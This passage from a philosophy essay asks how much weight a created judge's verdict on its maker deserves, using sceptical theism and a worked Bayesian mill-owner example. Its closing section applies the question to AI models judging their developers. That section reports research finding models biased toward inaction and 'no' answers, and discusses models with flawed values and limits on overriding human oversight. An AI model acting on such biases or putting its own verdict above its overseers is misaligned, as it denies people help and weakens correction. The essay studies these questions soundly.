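Sceptical theists believe in God but doubt that we can tell whether he has a good enough reason for what he does or allows. They can agree that a good being would need such a reason. So, unlike Mansel, they can accept the creature's moral standard and question only whether she knows enough to apply it to God.

Morriston discusses a version by the philosopher Michael Bergmann, who argues that there may be goods and evils we have never thought of, and connections between them that we don't know about. We may also be unable to work out the total value of a complicated situation. On this view, we can condemn a man who watches a toddler drown in a shallow pond, because it is hard to imagine what reason he could have, but we can't condemn God for allowing it, since God may have reasons we could never imagine.

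Someone who concludes that God has no good reason because she can't see one makes what the philosopher Alvin Plantinga calls a "noseeum" inference, after the tiny biting flies. If you look into a tent and see no dog, there is probably no dog, but there may still be plenty of noseeums. Sceptical theists think God's reasons, like the flies, could easily exist without our seeing them. Morriston grants that an all-knowing god would probably have some purposes we can't understand.

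His complaint about the massacres is different, because the Bible gives reasons for them and he thinks those reasons are bad, rather than merely failing to see a good one. A sceptical theist can answer that the reasons look bad only because we can't see God's whole plan.

Morriston imagines that the Governor of Texas announces an order from God to kill every member of a polygamist sect. Everyone would think the governor had lost his mind. But if we have no idea whether killing a whole community would do more good than harm, we can't dismiss his claim by saying that a good god would never order it.

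Copan and Flannagan reply that the governor is not a prophet. They say Christians agree that revelation with the authority of scripture ended with the apostles, and that we can test a supposed prophet by his character and by whether his predictions come true. Moral Apologetics comments that their case would be stronger if they had given reasons for thinking such revelation has ended. Besides, most of us would reject the governor's claim before checking any of his predictions, because of what he says God wants.

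Other critics say that sceptical theism would undermine our moral judgements about our own actions as well. If God may have a good reason to let a toddler drown, then for all a passer-by knows, it would be better overall not to pull him out. Morriston mentions this objection but doesn't endorse it.

Sceptical theists can answer that people should act on the goods and evils they know about. The passer-by knows that drowning is terrible for the child. Leaving him in the water might have some unknown benefit, but so might saving him, and she has no reason to think the first is more likely. So she should save him. The critic may then ask why unknown benefits don't also cancel out when we judge God. The sceptical theist can reply that whether God was justified depends on what he knows, not on what we know.

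That answer is reasonable about rescuing children, but it doesn't explain why we should trust God. If God may have unknown reasons for allowing or commanding anything, he may also have unknown reasons for deceiving us. Mill's objection to Mansel then applies again, because the believer can't rely on God's promises. Morriston makes a similar point about scripture. If God's reasons are beyond us, he may have had a good one for letting serious moral errors into the Bible, so we can't infer from his goodness that it contains none.

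The same doubt applies to conscience. A believer may trust her conscience because a good god gave it to her. But if she can't tell what a good god would do, she can't rule out that he had a good reason to give her a misleading one. She would need some other reason to trust it, and the woman whose son died could appeal to that reason too.

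## How much weight should a judgement have if its target shaped the judge?

A maker could give those he makes a misleading conscience or a reliable one. So to decide how far to trust someone's opinion of her maker, we need to know what he was trying to produce and how good he was at it.

Suppose the owner of a cotton mill takes in orphans, raises them in a house beside the mill, and teaches them everything they know about right and wrong. From the age of nine, they work at his looms. Years later, an inspector asks one of them, Edith, whether the owner was right to make them work.

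Edith is a created reasoner, but her upbringing is no reason to ignore her answer. The inspector should ask how likely she would be to give that answer if the owner had acted rightly, and how likely she would be to give it if he had acted wrongly. The owner's influence on her matters only because it changes these two probabilities.

### Four makers

A good and able maker would want to teach Edith right from wrong, and would succeed. She would rarely condemn him, because he would rarely deserve it. A good but fallible maker would want the same thing but make mistakes, as loving parents do when they pass on prejudices they haven't noticed. If she condemned him, she might have seen an error he had missed, or she might be making one he had taught her.

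An indifferent maker would care only whether the orphans could run the looms. The orphans would pick up their morals from one another and from what they overheard in the street. Nothing would bias Edith in the owner's favour, but nobody would have tried to make her moral sense accurate either. Natural selection, if we count it as a maker, is an indifferent one.

A hostile maker would want to exploit the orphans, and they would be easier to exploit if they were grateful. He would teach them that obedience is the greatest virtue, so Edith would rarely condemn him, however badly he behaved.

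Suppose the inspector starts by thinking that all four are equally likely, and estimates how often each would produce someone who condemned him:

| Maker | Chance that Edith condemns him | Probability of this maker if she condemns him | Probability of this maker if she approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good and able | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Good but fallible | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Indifferent | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
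| Hostile | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.29 |

Edith's approval does little to distinguish the best maker from the worst, since both would have produced it. Her condemnation makes a good and able maker much less likely, but it also counts against a hostile one, who would have tried to prevent it. Her condemnation mainly suggests that her maker did not care what she thought.

These figures are invented, and the last row depends on what the hostile maker wants. If he enjoyed being hated, he would produce critics, and their condemnation would be strong evidence that he was hostile.

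### Why approval and disapproval differ

Suppose the inspector now learns that the owner made the orphans thank him at every supper and punished anyone who complained. The inspector estimates that Edith would approve of the work with probability 0.95 if it was right, and 0.85 if it was wrong. Before she answers, the inspector assigns a probability of 0.5 to the work having been right.

If she approves:

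(0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.5) = 0.475 / 0.90 ≈ 0.53

If she disapproves:

(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.025 / 0.10 = 0.25

Her approval hardly matters, because the owner's training would probably have produced it even if the work was wrong. Her disapproval matters much more because, though unlikely either way, it is three times as likely if the work was wrong as if it was right.

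The inspector will not often get this stronger evidence, because Edith has a 90% chance of approving. Her approval would leave the inspector about as undecided as before.

We should discount whichever judgement the maker was trying to produce, and that may be disapproval. Suppose the owner wanted visitors to admire his humility, so he taught the orphans to find fault with him. Edith might then disapprove with probability 0.95 if the work was wrong and 0.85 if it was right. Her disapproval would lower the probability that it was right only from 0.5 to 0.47, while her approval would raise it to 0.75.

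### Faults in the making

Disapproval can also result from training that went wrong. Perhaps one of the teachers was so harsh that some of the orphans came to resent everything the owner did, and would have condemned him even if he had sent them to a good school. If this happened to 10% of them, whether or not the work was right, the chance that Edith disapproves becomes:

If the work was right: 0.10 + (0.90 × 0.05) = 0.145

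If the work was wrong: 0.10 + (0.90 × 0.15) = 0.235

Her disapproval then lowers the probability that the work was right to 0.38, not 0.25. If the harsh teacher affected more of the orphans, it would count for even less:

| Share who condemn the owner whatever he does | Chance of disapproval if the work was right | Chance of disapproval if it was wrong | Probability that it was right, given disapproval |
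|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.145 | 0.235 | 0.38 |
| 30% | 0.335 | 0.405 | 0.45 |

In the last row, about four in five of the orphans who disapprove do so because of the fault, and the inspector learns very little from any one of them.

This assumes that the fault is equally common whether or not the owner acted rightly. But an owner who exploits children may also be careless about who teaches them. If the fault affected 20% of the orphans when the work was wrong and 10% when it was right, Edith's disapproval would lower the probability to 0.31. Even a resentful answer can be evidence against him if owners who act wrongly cause more resentment.

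The inspector can look for signs that Edith's objection comes from resentment. If she also condemns the owner for feeding the orphans, she probably resents everything about him. If she praises the food and the schoolroom but objects to the looms, and describes a girl who lost two fingers, resentment is a worse explanation. The inspector can then ask people from another town, whom the owner never taught, whether the injury is a good reason to object.

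Questioning more of the orphans may not help as much. Two independent judgements like Edith's, with no faults in the training, would lower the probability that the work was right to 0.10. But if the same teacher prejudiced both witnesses, the inspector learns little more from the second.

### Does the judgement undermine itself?

If the owner was a bad man, Edith has less reason to trust the moral sense he gave her, and so less reason to think he was bad. But if she stops thinking he was bad, she loses her reason to distrust her moral sense, and so regains her reason to think he was bad. Lewis thought that anyone who accused a creator of wickedness was caught in a similar loop.

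She can get out of it by asking how likely she would be to condemn each kind of owner, instead of revising one belief at a time. Suppose she makes assumptions that are very unfavourable to her own judgement:

- A good owner gives people an accurate moral sense nine times in ten, and a bad owner never does.
- Someone with an accurate moral sense has a 5% chance of condemning a good owner.
- Someone with a worthless moral sense has a 50% chance of condemning the owner, whatever he is like.

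She would then condemn a good owner with probability (0.9 × 0.05) + (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.095, and a bad one with probability 0.5. If she was undecided at first, condemning him should lower her confidence that he was good to 16% and make her about 92% confident that her moral sense is worthless.

These conclusions are compatible. If a watch with a famous maker's name on it runs backwards, you can't use it to tell the time, but you have good evidence that the maker didn't make it. Similarly, Edith's condemnation is evidence against the owner because a good owner probably wouldn't have produced it.

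If her moral sense is worthless, she has little reason left to believe her original, specific charge that it was wrong to put children to work. She knows only that someone good would probably have brought her up differently.

Even this conclusion fails if the loop makes bad owners produce critics no more often than good ones do. Suppose a bad owner taught gratitude so well that only 9.5% of his orphans condemned him. Edith's condemnation would then be equally likely in either case, so it would not be evidence for either. If bad owners taught gratitude better still, and only 2% of their orphans condemned them, her condemnation would raise the probability that her owner was good to 0.83.

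It also fails if she distrusts all her moral beliefs. She assumed that a good owner would want her to know right from wrong, which is partly a moral belief. Without that belief, she can't say what a good owner would have done, so she can't start her calculation.

But people are usually bad in particular ways. A greedy owner has a reason to teach children that hard work is a duty, and much less reason to mislead them about sharing their toys. If Edith concludes that he was greedy, she should distrust the lessons that served his interests. Her condemnation goes against those interests, so his greed does not explain it. Similarly, if a grocer rigs his scales to overstate weight and your bag still comes out underweight, you can be sure it is underweight.

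People sometimes use one part of their moral sense to correct another. Evans (2020), in *Worldviews, Moral Seemings, and Moral Epistemology*, describes someone whose racist society has taught her to see people of another race as untrustworthy. Once she realises that this is prejudice, she discounts the impression, even if they still look untrustworthy to her. The same society presumably taught her many of the beliefs about fairness that helped her recognise the prejudice.

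Like Huemer, Evans thinks that how an act seems to us gives some support to a moral judgement about it, unless other reasons defeat that support. On this view, what Edith learns about the owner weakens her judgement to the extent that it gives her a specific reason for doubt. She does not have to start again with no moral beliefs.

### Does a reliable moral sense need a maker?

Edith can compare the owner's lessons with what people in other towns believe. But if a god or natural selection gave everyone their moral sense, there are no other towns. Some theists argue that we can reasonably trust it only if somebody meant it to be accurate. The philosopher Mark Linville has defended an argument of this kind, which begins much as Street's and Joyce's arguments do:

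- If naturalism is true, meaning that nothing exists beyond the natural world, our moral intuitions come from natural selection and social convention.
- Those processes favoured intuitions that were useful, whether or not they were true.
- So if naturalism is true, it would be a remarkable coincidence if our moral intuitions were largely correct.
- A good and powerful creator would want them to be largely correct and could make them so.
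- They are largely correct.
- So we have some reason to prefer theism to naturalism.

The argument is that theism better explains how any of us know right from wrong. This is consistent with atheists knowing it as well as anyone else. It is also consistent with evolution having produced the moral sense, since a creator could have arranged for evolution to produce an accurate one.

Realists who reject theism can dispute the third step by offering a third-factor explanation, and antirealists such as Street can deny that any coincidence is needed. Joyce would accept the first three steps and reject the fifth. The argument can persuade only someone who is more confident that we have moral knowledge than that naturalism is true.

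The fourth step is also open to doubt. If a good creator wanted us to see moral truths, it is surprising that so many people found slavery obviously acceptable. A theist can say that people have corrupted their consciences, or that the creator wanted them to work some things out for themselves. Both explanations are possible, but the more error the theory allows, the less strongly it predicts that our intuitions are largely correct. A sceptical theist can't easily use this step, since she can't rule out that a good god would mislead us.

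Alvin Plantinga's argument against naturalism is broader. He asks how likely it is that our minds are reliable about anything if both naturalism and evolution are true. He says natural selection favours useful behaviour, which false beliefs can produce. In one of his examples, an early human called Paul wants to be eaten by a tiger, but he runs away from every tiger he sees to look for another, because he thinks the one in front of him is unlikely to eat him. Paul's false belief keeps him alive only because it is combined with a desire that would otherwise be dangerous.

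Plantinga concludes that if naturalism and evolution are both true, the probability that our minds are reliable is low, or at least unknown to us. Anyone who accepts naturalism and evolution, and sees this, has a reason to distrust every belief her mind produces, including her belief in naturalism. So she can't rationally go on believing both naturalism and evolution. Plantinga is arguing against naturalism and does not claim that evolution is false.

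The usual reply is that it would be hard for a species to survive for long on mistakes that happened to cancel out, as Paul's do. A true belief about where a tiger is helps him to run from it, warn his children and set a trap. If the belief were false, he would need a different convenient mistake for each task. Plantinga can answer that this supports only beliefs about things like tigers, and naturalism is a belief about the whole of reality. But people can check much of their abstract reasoning against results, as engineers do when they build a bridge.

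This reply is less helpful in ethics because, as Street pointed out, failing to notice an independent moral truth doesn't get anyone killed. So the argument from moral knowledge avoids the best objection to Plantinga's argument. But it also proves less, because someone can avoid its conclusion by giving up moral realism, without distrusting her other beliefs.

### Trusting the gift and condemning the giver

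The woman whose son died of a painful disease is sure that her moral sense is reliable. If the argument from moral knowledge works, she can infer that somebody probably meant it to be reliable. But she also uses that moral sense when she judges that it was wrong for anyone who could easily have cured her son to do nothing.

She can keep both beliefs. The argument requires a maker who wanted people to see moral truths and could bring this about. According to the argument, a good maker would want this, but a cruel one might want it too, just as the cheating grocer needs one accurate pair of scales. So she could conclude that her maker gave her an accurate moral sense and acted badly. She could also decide that her son's death is better evidence against a good god than moral knowledge is for one, and look for another account of how we know right from wrong.

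A believer who uses this argument says that our moral intuitions are largely correct and that this is evidence of a god, so he can't reject her intuition merely because it is about that god. He may still answer, as a sceptical theist would, that she doesn't know what reasons the god had.

Evans argues that worldviews such as theism and naturalism affect what people think about moral knowledge, and that moral convictions can also reasonably affect people's worldviews. If that is right, and our certainty that cruelty is wrong can support theism, then our certainty that a particular death should have been prevented can count against it.

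### AI systems that judge their developers

Some companies now make AI systems that give moral opinions about the companies themselves. A large language model learns to produce text from a large amount of human writing, and its developer then trains it further to favor some responses over others. People disagree about whether anything seems right or wrong to such a system. Even if nothing does, its answers can be evidence, just as a thermometer's readings can, as long as they depend on the facts in the right way.

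*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and the company uses it in training. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic has much more influence over Claude than a parent has over a child, and that it has a commercial incentive that might affect which traits it encourages. They hope that Claude will reflect on the values and find that it endorses them.

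According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude also uses the constitution to produce training material, including rankings of possible responses, which can help train later versions. So one model's agreement with the constitution can help produce the next model's agreement. A later model that approves of the constitution is in much the same position as Edith when she thanks the owner at supper. Its approval may be correct, but we would expect that approval whether or not it was correct.

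Claude's disagreement with the document could be more informative. Anthropic writes that if Claude comes to disagree after genuine reflection, "we want to know about it". The company already asks current models for feedback and says its approach could change as a result, although it would have to balance any changes against other things, including its commercial strategy.

Two of the earlier complications apply here. The first is that disagreement may come from a fault in how the judge was made. Askell and colleagues say that training is far from perfect and that a model could turn out to have "harmful values or mistaken views". This is one of their reasons for asking Claude not to undermine human oversight, even when it is confident in its own reasoning. The request concerns what Claude does, so Claude's objections can still count as evidence. Similarly, an inspector can take Edith's complaint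 seriously without giving her control of the mill. The request does have a drawback if the model is right and the developer is wrong, and Askell and colleagues admit to discomfort about asking Claude to act in ways it might ultimately reject on ethical grounds.

The developer may also have trained the model to criticise. The constitution invites Claude to challenge anything in it and raises several objections itself. It says, for example, that a wiser and more coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. If Claude repeats this, it may only have learned the document well. An objection would be better evidence if the document does not suggest it and people outside Anthropic find the reasons for it convincing. Anthropic accepts that many good, wise and reasonable people disagree with its strategy, so there are outsiders who could assess those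 reasons.

Research on language models gives a further reason to check where a verdict comes from. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared several models with people on realistic moral dilemmas. The models favoured inaction more often than people did. Most of them also tended to answer "no", so rewording the question could reverse their advice. After comparing models with and without the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot, the researchers concluded that this training probably caused both tendencies. Newer models may behave differently.

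A model's tendency to answer "no" however a question is worded could easily pass for a moral judgement. If someone asks such a model whether its developer acted rightly and it answers "no", it seems to condemn the developer. But if it also answers "no" when asked whether the developer acted wrongly, its answers give us no reason to believe either one.

Researchers can test these systems in ways nobody could test Edith. They can describe the same conduct twice, once as the developer's and once as a rival's, and see whether the verdict changes. They can also invent conduct that nearly everyone agrees is wrong, attribute it to the developer, and count how often the model approves. That would let them estimate the figure that the inspector had to guess was 0.85.
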